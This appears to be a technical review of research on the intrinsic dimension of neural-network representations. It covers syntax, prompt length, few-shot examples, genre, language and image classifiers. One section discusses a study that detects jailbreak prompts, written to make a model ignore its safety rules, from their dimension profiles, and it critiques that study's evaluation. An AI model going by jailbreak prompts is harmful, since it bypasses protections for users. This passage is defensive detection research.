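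The centre-embedded and right-branching sentences had a low imbalance with no asymmetry, which fits with their nearly identical meanings. As a control, the researchers compared active sentences with their passive versions and found an imbalance close to zero. When they paired each active sentence with an unrelated passive one, the imbalance was about 1. But the matched active and passive sentences share almost all their words, as do the centre-embedded and right-branching ones, so a low value could reflect shared vocabulary as well as shared meaning. The researchers didn't apply the measure to the attachment pairs because their wording differs too much.

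Finally, the researchers removed one layer at a time, feeding the previous layer's output into the next one, and measured agreement, meaning how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four models, removing layers within the ordinary-text peak had an especially large effect. In Qwen, the drop in agreement specific to subordination came just after the peak, and in Gemma, a drop late in the peak was larger for coordination. Measuring the change in the whole distribution of predictions gave similar results. The other two contrasts showed no clear difference between their simpler and more complex sentences.

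The removal test provides causal evidence that these layers affect the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that their high dimension is responsible, because removing a layer removes everything it does. Whether the most likely token changes also depends on how close the leading candidates were beforehand. If they are closer for a subordinated sentence, a smaller disturbance can change which token is most likely, even if the layer contributes equally to processing both sentences.

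## Longer prompts and added examples

The sentences in these experiments have at most 18 words, while a prompt can have thousands. A longer text gives each point in a dataset-level cloud more context without adding points. In a prompt-level cloud, each extra token adds a point, which changes the estimated dimension even if the cloud keeps its shape.

### Extra tokens as extra points

Suppose that a prompt's N tokens fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly. The four nearest neighbours of a token at the centre take up about 4/N of the ball's volume. Volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the radius of this neighbourhood is (4/N)^(1/10) of the ball's radius:

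| Tokens in the prompt | Radius of the neighbourhood, as a share of the ball's |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | 71% |
| 1,024 | 57% |
| 8,192 | 47% |

Neighbourhoods this wide are hardly local. In addition, half the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 7% of its radius, so most tokens are near the edge and their neighbourhoods extend into empty space. This makes the estimate too low. Neighbourhoods are narrower in a longer prompt, so the estimate is usually higher.

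Viswanathan and colleagues cut every document to 1,024 tokens, which removes this difference between prompts, but their results therefore don't show how the dimension changes as a document gets longer. One could find out by comparing the first 1,024 tokens of a long document with its last 1,024. Both clouds would have the same number of points, but the later tokens would have far more context. *Layer by Layer* varied prompt length, but it used random tokens and measured prompt entropy rather than intrinsic dimension.

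### More context behind each point

There is little dataset-level evidence on ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues found similar profiles at 20 and 128 tokens, and concluded that 20 tokens cover the context that the models typically encode in a hidden state. Similar profiles are weak evidence for this, because two clouds of hidden states can have the same dimension and contain different information. A model might identify the topic much more reliably after 128 tokens without using more directions to represent it.

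The constructed sentences seem to show the opposite. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, the maximum dimension across layers largely increased with text length. It was highest for the 100-word Wikipedia sequences, followed by the 18-word sentences with four clauses. The 8-word sentences with centre-embedding or right-branching had a lower maximum, about the same as the attachment sentences, which average 13 words.

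The attachment sentences are over 50% longer than the 8-word sentences, so they should have had a higher intrinsic dimension. The researchers attribute the lower-than-expected value to the attachment clouds having fewer points. Another possible reason is that the two templates have the same number of slots. An 8-word sentence combines two people and two verbs, and an attachment sentence combines two people, a relative clause and an ending, so each has four slots. The four-clause sentences have eight. The number of free choices therefore accounts for the order of these three sets at least as well as length does.

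The researchers also shortened the four-clause sentences by deleting clauses from the middle, producing sentences such as "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering". The shorter sentences had a lower dimension and a smaller gap between subordination and coordination. With four clauses, the gap was clear in all six models. With three, it was weaker but present in most models, and with two it was slight or absent. The researchers infer that nesting has a recognisable effect only once it is deep enough. Deleting a clause also removes two free choices, so the shorter sentences differ from the longer ones in variety as well as depth.

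### When the collapse under shuffling appears

Lee and colleagues varied length more systematically, with four shorter versions of their 17-word template. The slots below are those in the templates as printed:

| Words | Slots | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | The nurse feeds the fox. |
| 8 | 6 | The Danish nurse feeds the orange fluffy fox. |
| 11 | 9 | The tall brilliant Danish nurse feeds the tiny orange fluffy fox. |
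| 15 | 11 | The brilliant Danish nurse feeds the tiny orange fluffy fox then comforts the tall banker. |
| 17 | 13 | The brilliant Danish nurse feeds the tiny fluffy orange fox then comforts the tall reliable Nepalese botanist. |

They averaged the dimension over the layers of the three Pythia models they had followed through training. Both intrinsic and linear dimension rose with length and levelled off at around 11 words, for both intact and shuffled sentences.

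The difference in intrinsic dimension between intact and shuffled sentences was about zero at five words and grew with length in all three models. The shortest sentences therefore don't show the collapse that Lee and colleagues found at 17 words. Their claim that shuffling collapses the intrinsic dimension at any length can't hold for five-word sentences if the difference there is zero. They suggest that a model represents a short sentence much as it would represent an unordered collection of the same words. This is plausible, since a reader could guess almost all of the original word order from "fox the feeds nurse the".

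But the table shows that length and the number of slots rise together, so this experiment can't separate them either. Lee and colleagues' data allow a better comparison, because tying the slots of the 17-word template in groups of four leaves three free choices, the same number as in the five-word template. If the two clouds had the same dimension, the number of choices would explain the effect of length. If the longer sentences still had a higher dimension, the extra words would matter in themselves, perhaps because they give the model more relations to represent.

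These results are all consistent with the near-identical profiles at 20 and 128 tokens if the dimension rises steeply over the first ten or so words and then flattens. Going from 5 to 11 words would then matter, while going from 20 to 128 tokens would not. The high dimension of the 100-word Wikipedia sequences doesn't contradict this, because Wikipedia text varies in many more ways than a template with eight slots. However, the templates stop at about the length where the ordinary text starts, so no single experiment covers the whole range of lengths.

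### Length and order varied together

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on ordinary text from WikiText. They varied both the length of the sequences (15 tokens or 500 to 600) and their order (original or shuffled), with 1,000 sequences for each of the four combinations.

All the sequences end in a full stop, so the last token is always the same and the points in a cloud of last tokens differ only because their contexts do. To keep this true of the shuffled versions, Haim and McNamee removed the final full stop, shuffled the words and put the full stop back at the end. This avoids a problem with the long passages of Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, where shuffling probably replaced many final full stops with other words. Haim and McNamee also built clouds from the fourth token from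 the end, which differs between sequences, and checked these against clouds from the third token from the end.

They scaled every hidden state to the same length, then measured each cloud with the participation ratio. Without scaling, a few very long vectors can dominate the variance. If one hidden state out of 1,000 were 100 times as long as the rest, it would account for about 91% of the sum of squared lengths, and the ratio would be close to 1 however varied the other 999 were. The unscaled results follow much the same trends but are less stable for Mistral.

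For the full stops, the ratio rose and then fell in the early layers before stabilizing. The varied tokens had a broader profile, often with several peaks. Ordered text tended to have a higher ratio than shuffled text in both kinds of cloud. Haim and McNamee also tested untrained models on short ordered sequences and found quite different profiles, so training produces the pattern.

This makes it less likely that a long context alone reverses the effect of shuffling on a dataset-level cloud. The evidence is moderate, because the ratio measures linear dimension, the clouds are small, and Haim and McNamee describe a tendency without giving figures. Their main plots also subtract the shuffled curve from the ordered one at each length to isolate the effect of order, and they don't discuss how the results at 15 tokens compare with those at 500.

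In a separate experiment, Haim and McNamee gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is". At each layer, they added a vector to a token's hidden state to push it towards another month. Changing the month in the question shifted the answer mainly when done in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token did so mainly in the final third. The rise and fall of the ratio for full stops therefore happens while the models are still processing the context.

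They also tested whether sequences with similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. For the varied tokens in ordered text, the angle between two hidden states was unrelated to the difference between their predictions in the early layers, but clearly related to it in the later layers. Shuffled text showed no consistent relation. Token order therefore affects how the geometry of the late layers relates to predictions, as well as how many directions the hidden states use.

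### Why two linear measures can disagree

Haim and McNamee's result does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that shuffling raises the linear dimension. Lee and colleagues used the 99% component count, and the same change in a cloud can lower the participation ratio and raise the count. For example, if an ordered cloud has all its variance spread evenly over ten directions, both measures are 10. If the shuffled cloud has half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over 100 others, the ratio falls to about 4 and the count rises to 99.

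More generally, if one direction holds a share s of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/s², however many other directions there are. With 1,000 small directions instead of 100, the count in the example would be 981, but the ratio would still be just below 4.

We don't know whether real shuffled text has this shape. There is a hint of it in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, where a few coordinates of the hidden states take very large values on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues plotted both the participation ratio and the component count for intact and shuffled sentences, so the two measures can be compared on the same clouds, but they set the ratio aside and don't say whether shuffling raised or lowered it. Another possible cause is the last word, which shuffling changes in their sentences but not in Haim and McNamee's.

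### Worked examples in the prompt

People often lengthen a prompt by putting worked examples, which are questions with their answers, before the question they want answered. This usually improves the model's answers without changing its parameters. If the dimension depended only on the prompt's length, any added text of the same length would change it in the same way.

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They gave the models zero, one, two or five worked examples, kept the last token's hidden state, and estimated the intrinsic dimension with GRIDE at k = 16.

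In Llama 3 8B, the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with no examples and 16.5 with five. Training the model further on the task had a larger effect, raising the peak to 21 without any examples. In the older Llama 2 family, the peak was less distinct, and the 7-billion-parameter model had none.

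The examples also changed how the questions were grouped. In the first half of the network, Doimo and colleagues found 60 to 70 dense clusters when the prompt contained examples, and fewer than 40 when it didn't. With five examples, the clusters matched the subjects closely. In Llama 3 8B, an index of this match, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match, rose from below 0.27 to 0.82. Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt helps the model identify the subject earlier.

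Some of this grouping may occur because the prompts share text. The example set has only five per subject, so all the questions in a subject get the same five examples, in varying order. Their prompts are therefore mostly the same text, and their last tokens would probably be close together whether or not the model had understood the subject. This could also change the dimension, because a question's nearest neighbours would mostly be other questions with the same examples.

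Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, went up to 20 examples. They tested Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on MMLU and two other sets of questions, with 5,000 prompts for each condition, and used TwoNN on the last tokens. They summarise each profile by its average over the layers. This average rose until there were about five to ten examples, and then levelled off or fell. Doimo and colleagues had stopped at five, so the two studies agree on the range they share. (They disagree about further training, which gave a lower dimension than examples did in Janapati and Ji's experiments.)

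Janapati and Ji drew each prompt's examples at random from a pool of 1,000. They worried that reusing examples might make prompts artificially similar and cause the dimension to level off. Two prompts with five examples each share 0.025 examples on average. With 20 each, they share 0.4, and about a third of pairs have at least one in common. When Janapati and Ji repeated the experiment on larger question sets without reusing any examples, the dimension still rose and then levelled off, so reuse is unlikely to be the cause.

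Their explanation is that additional examples make the task clearer to the model, so its hidden states for different questions become more alike. This could explain why the intrinsic dimension later falls, but not why it first rises. The rise may have a simpler cause. Each prompt has its own random examples, so adding more makes the contexts more varied, and the hidden states at the last tokens may reflect this variety even if the model learns nothing from the examples.

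Janapati and Ji also report that in five of six experiments, the dimension was highest at or near the number of examples that gave the best accuracy. They propose using the dimension to decide how many examples to include. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because accuracy usually levelled off as well. Any number of examples beyond that point would count as near the best.

### Random and shuffled examples

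Replacing the examples with nonsense of the same length is one way to test whether their content matters. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) did this in *Reasoning in Large Language Models* with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions. But their "intrinsic dimension" is a different quantity from the one in the other studies.

Cosentino and Shekkizhar start from the fact that an attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in each layer) outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token up to the current position. The weighted averages of two vectors form a line segment and those of three form a triangle, so the averages of m vectors fill a shape with at most m − 1 dimensions. Adding up these limits across the heads gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions in which the attention output can vary. Strictly, every token counts because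 attention weights are never exactly zero, so Cosentino and Shekkizhar count only the tokens with a weight above 0.1.

The result describes one token in one prompt and does not use distances between points. It is also only an upper bound, because the vectors may lie along far fewer directions. A head's weights add up to 1, so at most nine tokens per head can have weights above 0.1. The count is therefore closer to a measure of how attention is distributed than to the dimension of a point cloud.

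Researchers took about 300 school maths questions that the model had answered wrongly and put 1 to 10 worked examples before each one. The more the dimension count rose at the last layer, the more likely the model was to answer correctly, and this also held for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the early layers, the dimension count varied widely whether or not the answer was correct.

The control experiment added random tokens or the shuffled text of the examples. At the first layer, any added text raised the count. At the last layer, the rise was limited, and with random tokens the count could fall. Extra length alone isn't enough to raise the last-layer count, and the added text seems to need some meaning.

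The link to correct answers is less convincing. With random or shuffled text, the model still answered about 40% of the questions correctly, which Cosentino and Shekkizhar describe as similar to its result with real examples. They had selected questions that the model got wrong, so almost any change to the prompt would correct some of the answers. Much of the improvement with real examples could have the same cause.

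No one seems to have run this control with a nearest-neighbour estimate. It would compare three sets of prompts with the same questions and amount of added text: real examples, the same examples with their words shuffled, and random tokens. If all three raised the peak equally, the increase that Doimo and colleagues found would come from the added variety between prompts. If only the real examples raised it, the increase would depend on what the model extracts from them.

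## Genres, domains and languages

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to change in a text. A novel and a chemistry paper differ in vocabulary, subject, sentence length and repetition at once, so comparing them can seldom show why their dimension profiles differ. Such comparisons do show how much the profile varies across the kinds of text that models usually read, which anyone using it to detect unusual input needs to know.

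### Three corpora

In the profiles of Cheng and colleagues, the peak begins at nearly the same layer for all three corpora but is lowest on BookCorpus. The layer where the peak begins therefore seems to depend mainly on the model, while the peak's height also depends on the text.

Their explanation is that lower-cased novels are the least like the models' training data. This fits the shuffling result, since shuffled text is even less like that data and has an even lower peak. But the developers of OPT, Pythia and OLMo have published their training data, and all three sets include books, so the missing capitals are probably more unusual than the genre.

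A narrower genre could have the same effect. The Pile mixes code, web pages and research papers, so its samples differ more from one another than 10,000 fragments of novels do. Fewer features would vary between the points taken from novels, even if the model handled fiction well. Lower-casing could also reduce the variety directly, because "The" and "the" become the same last token.

The neighbourhood scale is unlikely to explain the lower BookCorpus estimates. In every model, k is no larger for BookCorpus than for the other two corpora, which would raise the BookCorpus estimates, if anything.

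Two simple tests would help separate the explanations. Lower-casing the Wikipedia text would show how much the missing capitals matter. Taking all the sequences from one part of the Pile, such as its research papers, would give a narrow genre that is still in Pythia's training data.

### Types of question

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, also profile intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 openly available models. They turned several datasets into multiple-choice questions on grammar, news topics, sentiment, cause and effect, and academic subjects. They kept the hidden state of each prompt's last token, where the model has to choose an answer.

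In the Llama models, the profile peaked sharply on COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and was flatter on the science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Joshi and colleagues describe COPA as a reasoning task and these MMLU questions as fact retrieval, and suggest that the model compresses its representations just before it commits to an answer. They stress that this link is only a correlation.

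The two datasets also differ in other ways. COPA questions are a sentence or two long and have two options, while MMLU questions have four options and vary more in length and subject. Many MMLU science questions require calculation, so they probably test more than retrieval.

Joshi and colleagues also found the sharp peak in a different place from the other studies. They measured both the hidden state and the output of the feed-forward step, which the layer adds to the hidden state. The peak was clear in the feed-forward output, but the dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly. The contrast between COPA and MMLU is therefore weak evidence about the peak that Cheng and colleagues found.

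They also report that the hump appeared only when a model's accuracy rose well above its baseline. The profile therefore seems to depend on both the words in the question and whether the model can do the task. A fair comparison between subjects would need questions of the same length and format that the model answers equally well.

### Science, news and fiction

The most detailed evidence on genre gives one number per text rather than a profile across layers. It comes from *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023), which applies a different estimator, the persistent homology dimension, to prompt-level point clouds. The researchers chose this estimator because it handled noise and small samples better than the alternatives they tried.

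The estimator uses the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points in a cloud. If n points fill a d-dimensional region of fixed size, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). The network has n − 1 links, so its total length grows roughly as

n · n^(−1/d) = n^(1 − 1/d).

Plotting the logarithm of the network length against the logarithm of the number of tokens, n, gives a line with slope κ = 1 − 1/d, so d = 1/(1 − κ). Tulchinskii and colleagues take random subsets of a text's tokens, from small to large, and fit the line to the subsets' network lengths. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the length by 1.85 at d = 9 and by 1.81 at d = 7. Overestimating the slope by 0.01 raises an estimate of 9 to 9.9.

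Tulchinskii and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension differed little between genres of English. For token embeddings from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the average was 9.5 for Wikipedia articles, 9.2 for Reddit stories and 9.6 for Stack Exchange answers, with a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3 within each genre.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, disagree, although four people worked on both papers. They used the same estimator on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and RoBERTa, and a much wider range of sources. With Gemma, the sources fell into three groups:

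| Group | Examples | Average dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | arXiv papers, medical papers | 7.5 to 8 |
| News and information | CNN, Wikipedia | 8 to 9 |
| Opinion, forums and fiction | essays, forum discussions, reviews, short stories | 9 to 10.5 |

Medical papers had the lowest dimension and short stories the highest, and the sources ranked in nearly the same order in all three models. The studies may disagree partly because they cover different genres. The 2023 table has no scientific writing, the group with the lowest values. But the difference in genres doesn't explain why fiction is slightly below Wikipedia in the earlier study and clearly above it in the later one.

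If the later result is right, fiction has the highest dimension when each token is a point and the lowest peak dimension when each text is a point. This is consistent with the account of shuffling based on varying features. Fragments of two novels may resemble each other more than fragments of two Wikipedia articles do, while the scene, speaker and mood change more within a story than within an article. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two results use fiction from different collections, and one concerns the middle layers and the other the last.

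Pedashenko and colleagues relate the differences mostly to vocabulary. Texts with more varied words had a higher dimension (correlation of 0.49 with one measure of variety in Gemma), and texts that repeated content words from one sentence to the next had a lower one (−0.40). Measures of grammatical variety correlated only weakly with dimension. Scientific prose repeats its technical terms, so it has a low dimension even though many people find it hard to read.

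A more controlled comparison, of 189 texts each written at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels, gave a similar result. The elementary versions had an average dimension of 9.5, and the advanced versions had a dimension at least as high as fiction. Each text's three versions share a subject, so the difference must come from how they are written, and the elementary versions do repeat more words.

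Pedashenko and colleagues also looked for the features inside Gemma most closely related to the dimension, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features linked to formal, report-like writing were associated with a lower dimension, and those linked to personal or narrative writing with a higher one. Pushing the model along one of these features while it wrote changed its style as expected. They call the effects causal, but the examples they print show only that the style changed, not that the dimension did.

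Once Pedashenko and colleagues allowed for text length, they found that the dimension was nearly uncorrelated with surprisal, except among texts of very low dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong correlation in documents of equal length from the Pile. But Pedashenko and colleagues had discarded any text with an estimate below 2 or above 18. This probably removed the most repetitive texts, which could produce much of the correlation in the Pile.

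None of these sources is a collection of program code. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni included Java code, but they give one number per dataset instead of a profile across layers.

### Machine-written text

Tulchinskii and colleagues proposed detecting machine-written text by its intrinsic dimension, which averaged about 1.5 lower than that of human text in every language they tested. They again computed one dimension per text, and their generators were GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5. Pedashenko and colleagues note that the gap is smaller for newer models.

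One of their experiments suggests why. They gave 1,000 prompts to two versions of Qwen3 8B, one trained only to continue text and one trained further to follow instructions. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The dimension of the first version's output rose quickly as the temperature went from 0.2 to 0.8, then levelled off. At low temperatures, this version tended to repeat itself. The instruction-trained version repeated itself less, and the dimension of its output rose slowly and steadily.

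Pedashenko and colleagues found very low intrinsic dimension for looping text and very high intrinsic dimension for disconnected fragments. Extreme values therefore seem to be a better sign of broken text than of machine authorship, and the low dimension of older machine text may come largely from repetition.

### Profiles across languages

No one seems to have published nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension across the layers of one multilingual model for several languages. The closest work measures linear dimension.

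*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) reports intrinsic dimension across the layers of Qwen3 8B for five English corpora and one Chinese corpus. The cloud at each layer holds about 100,000 tokens pooled from many texts, so it is neither a dataset-level nor a prompt-level cloud. Each point is a token's wide activation vector inside the feed-forward step, not its hidden state. The dimension is the smallest number of principal components that reconstruct these points with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that a point and its reconstruction have the same direction.

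The Chinese profile had almost the same shape as the English ones. Across layers, its correlation with them ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, much like the correlations among the English corpora (0.95 to 0.99). The lowest correlation was with HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions that also differed most from the other English corpora. The Chinese text needed more components, on average by 6.4% of the layer's width, and the increase was similar at every layer.

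Kim concludes that the profile reflects the model's weights and not the text. That is reasonable for the profile's shape, but a correlation can't detect a difference in height, because doubling every value in a profile leaves its correlation with the original at 1. The text changed the height more than the shape, as in the comparison of BookCorpus with the other corpora. All six corpora were ordinary text, so the result doesn't imply that shuffled text would give the same profile.

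*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also covers linear dimension by language and layer. It describes each language's hidden states as lying in a space with fewer dimensions than the model's full hidden space. The centres of these spaces are far apart in the first and last few layers and closer together in the middle. This fits with the idea that the middle layers process meaning in a partly shared way across languages. If so, the dimension profiles of different languages might agree best around the peak. This prediction still needs testing, because two sets of hidden states can have nearby centres but different dimensions.

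### Single numbers across languages

Tulchinskii and colleagues reported that human-written text has an intrinsic dimension of about 9 in several languages with alphabets and about 7 in Chinese. For languages other than English, they used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. An account of the study by AIRI, a Russian research institute where some of them worked, gives about 10 for Italian and Spanish and about 7 for Japanese and Chinese, all on Wikipedia text. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024), a study of machine-written Hindi, reports a dimension of 6 to 7 for Hindi texts.

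These estimates are one number per text, and they don't show that some languages are simpler than others. The model receives only the tokens that its tokenizer produces from the text, and the tokenizer can change the estimate in at least two ways.

Tokenization affects how much text a point cloud covers. If a tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word in one language and 3 in another, a 300-token passage holds about 230 words in the first and 100 in the second. The shorter passage will probably cover fewer subjects.

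A tokenizer that breaks words into short pieces also makes tokens repeat more often. Pedashenko and colleagues found that a token's nearest neighbour is usually closer when it is a copy of the same token. More copies therefore shorten the network connecting the tokens, which can change how its length grows and so change the estimated dimension.

One of their experiments gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. They replaced a fifth of the letters in English texts with look-alike characters from other alphabets, but made sure that identical words stayed identical. The pattern of repeated words didn't change, and a person could still read the text, but the tokenizer would have split many words differently. The estimates were:

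| Model | Original text | With look-alike letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemma | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen | 8.1 | 8.9 |

The fall in RoBERTa is larger than the gap of about 2 between the alphabetic languages and Chinese. This doesn't prove that tokenization causes the gap, because the altered words are also harder for the model to recognise. XLM-R has its own tokenizer too, and may have seen far more text in some languages than in others. A better test would use translations of the same documents and several multilingual models with different tokenizers. If the order of the languages changed from model to model, it would reflect the models and their tokenizers more than the languages.

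### A detector for malicious prompts

If unusual text changes the profile, the profile might help detect it. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They estimated the dimension of each prompt's cloud at every layer of Llama and gave the whole profile to a linear classifier, which adds up the layers' values with learned weights and compares the total with a threshold.

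They used three public collections, with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. They repeated the test on shorter prompts, and compared the profile with a second classifier that used the entropy of the provisional predictions at each layer, from the tuned lens:

| Set | Profile, 500 to 1,000 tokens | Profile, 100 to 500 tokens | Entropy, 500 to 1,000 tokens | Entropy, 100 to 500 tokens |
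| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MALICIOUS | 94% | 79% to 91% | 96% | 97% to 98% |
| JAILBREAK | 92% | 59% to 68% | 65% | 88% to 98% |
| ATTACK | 90% | 88% to 89% | 98% | 96% to 97% |

On the longer prompts, the profile did much better than two language models built to screen for unsafe content, which scored between 52% and 80%.

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on short prompts to the estimator's need for many tokens. That may explain the gradual decline on MALICIOUS. But on ATTACK, accuracy was almost the same at 100 to 200 tokens as on the long prompts, and on JAILBREAK it was only 68% at 400 to 500 tokens. By contrast, the entropy classifier scored low on JAILBREAK's long prompts and high on its short ones. This suggests that the long and short prompts in that set differ in more than length, perhaps because they come from different sources.

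It is also unclear whether the classifier detects malicious intent or just genre. The benign texts in ATTACK came from the Pile, so the classifier had to separate jailbreak prompts from web pages, code and research papers. A classifier that could only tell instructions from documents would do well on this set. Genre alone changed the average dimension by two or three in Pedashenko and colleagues' results, so the profile could plausibly distinguish instructions from documents.

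This objection is weaker for the other two sets, which came with their own benign prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues report that the classifier transferred well when trained on one set and tested on the others, particularly from MALICIOUS and ATTACK. But jailbreak prompts may share a style as well as an aim, since many are long, elaborate instructions to an assistant. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that engineered prompts dominate public test sets and don't resemble ordinary use.

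Longer prompts usually give higher estimates, so if the malicious prompts in a set tend to be longer, their length could also help the classifier. Testing a classifier given only the token count would show how much length contributes.

One could test for intent by matching the benign and malicious groups in style. The benign group would include long, elaborate but harmless instructions, and the malicious group would include harmful requests in plain wording. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the profile would carry some information about intent, but if accuracy fell towards 50%, the classifier would have learned to recognise a style of writing.

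Even then, the accuracy would be too low for the classifier to work alone. If one prompt in 1,000 were malicious and the classifier were right 90% of the time on both kinds, it would flag about 100 harmless prompts for every malicious one it caught.

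## Altered and unfamiliar images

Most image networks take in a whole picture at once, so the question of whether to keep the last token or all of them doesn't arise. Each layer turns a picture into one long list of numbers (its activations), and the cloud has one point per image, like a dataset-level cloud. In ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories, Doimo found that intrinsic dimension rose and fell once across the layers for 90,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the same number of ImageNet images, intrinsic dimension had two peaks in the largest version of iGPT, a transformer that completes images pixel by pixel, but only one in the smallest version.

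### Digits with random brightness

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the layers in 14 image classifiers, and found that it rose in the early layers when the inputs were photographs. It did not rise early in a small network they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They suspected that photographs differ a lot in features that don't help identify the object, such as brightness and contrast, and that the first layers discard these differences.

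To test this, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each digit image, multiplied it by 100 and added the result to every pixel. This made an image's brightness unrelated to the digit it showed. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. The small network, trained on the altered digits, still classified about 98% of them correctly, and its profile now rose in the first layers before falling.

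Varying the brightness should raise the true dimension by one, because brightness is a new independent variable, but it lowers the estimate. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so adding c to every pixel moves its point by c·√784 = 28c, which is up to 2,800 here. If pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, two ordinary digits are only about 10 apart. The altered images therefore form a very long, thin cloud. An image's nearest neighbours are mostly images of similar brightness, and the TwoNN estimate is close to that of a line.

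A network can easily remove the added brightness. These classifiers are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image. Each output of the first layer starts as a weighted sum of a patch of pixels, so adding c to every pixel changes that sum by c times the sum of the weights. If a filter's weights add up to zero, the added brightness cancels out, the points return to roughly their old spacing, and the estimate rises again.

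This also shows how the estimated dimension can rise in the early layers even though Schulte proved that a layer can't increase the true dimension. Discarding brightness lowers the true dimension by one, but it raises the estimate because the cloud of points is no longer stretched out like a thread.

Ansuini and colleagues conclude that irrelevant low-level features in the input can cause the early rise, and they suggest that the first layers of a trained network prune such features. The experiment shows that these features can cause a rise, but the added brightness is far larger than anything in real photographs.

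*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) estimates the dimension of raw pixels before and after giving each image the same contrast. For ImageNet photographs of koalas the estimate rose from 45 to 70, and for butterflies from 59 to 104. For handwritten threes it rose only from 20.2 to 20.8. This fits the explanation that differences in contrast can hide the dimension, since digits have little irrelevant contrast to remove. However, the estimate also barely changed for birds and cats in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, so contrast doesn't hide the dimension of every set of photographs.

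The network in the digit experiment was trained on the altered digits, so the experiment changed the training as well as the input. Giving altered digits to the network trained on ordinary ones would isolate the effect of the input, although that network would probably misclassify most of them.

Ansuini and colleagues also trained the small network on unaltered digits with randomly assigned labels. The network memorised the labels, and the intrinsic dimension of its layers grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. The usual fall towards the output therefore seems to depend on the network learning a real pattern. Because only the training changed, the experiment doesn't show how a trained network represents unusual images.

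### Categories of photograph

Giving one trained network different categories of image is a cleaner way to change only the input. Huang and colleagues did this with AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They drew three samples of 500 images from each of seven categories. The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension through the layers recurred across the categories, the samples and three estimators, including TwoNN.

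In AlexNet, the median TwoNN estimates were 29.7 at the input, 69.1, 65.3 and 38.6 after the three pooling steps (which shrink the representation), and 28.0, 21.7 and 17.2 in the last three layers. These closely match the average profile that Ansuini and colleagues published seven years earlier.

The height of the peak is far less certain than its recurrence. The estimator that Huang and colleagues developed uses the ratios of neighbour distances, as GRIDE does, and also the angles between the directions to a point's neighbours. It picks the dimension whose simulated clouds match best on both. The "full" version requires the average angle to match, while the "profiled" version ignores the average and compares only the spread of the angles:

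| Network | Depth of the profiled peak | Profiled, peak | Profiled, output | Full, same layer as the peak | Full, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 22.2% | 115 | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 23.5% | 197 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 | 47.4% | 248 | 33 | 37 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 42.9% | 245 | 31 | 37 | 24 |

In the full version, AlexNet has a lower dimension at the supposed peak than at the output. A good reason to prefer the profiled version is that the full estimate falls when some images produce much larger activations than others, because the average angle between neighbours shrinks. On a simulated 70-dimensional cloud with such differences, the full version gave about 23 and the profiled version about 67. Still, whether AlexNet and VGG-16 have a peak at all depends on how one treats the angles.

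The categories are also fairly similar. They are koalas, monarch butterflies and five breeds of dog, and all were in the networks' training data. The study therefore gives good evidence that the profile is stable across familiar animals, but it doesn't test unfamiliar images.

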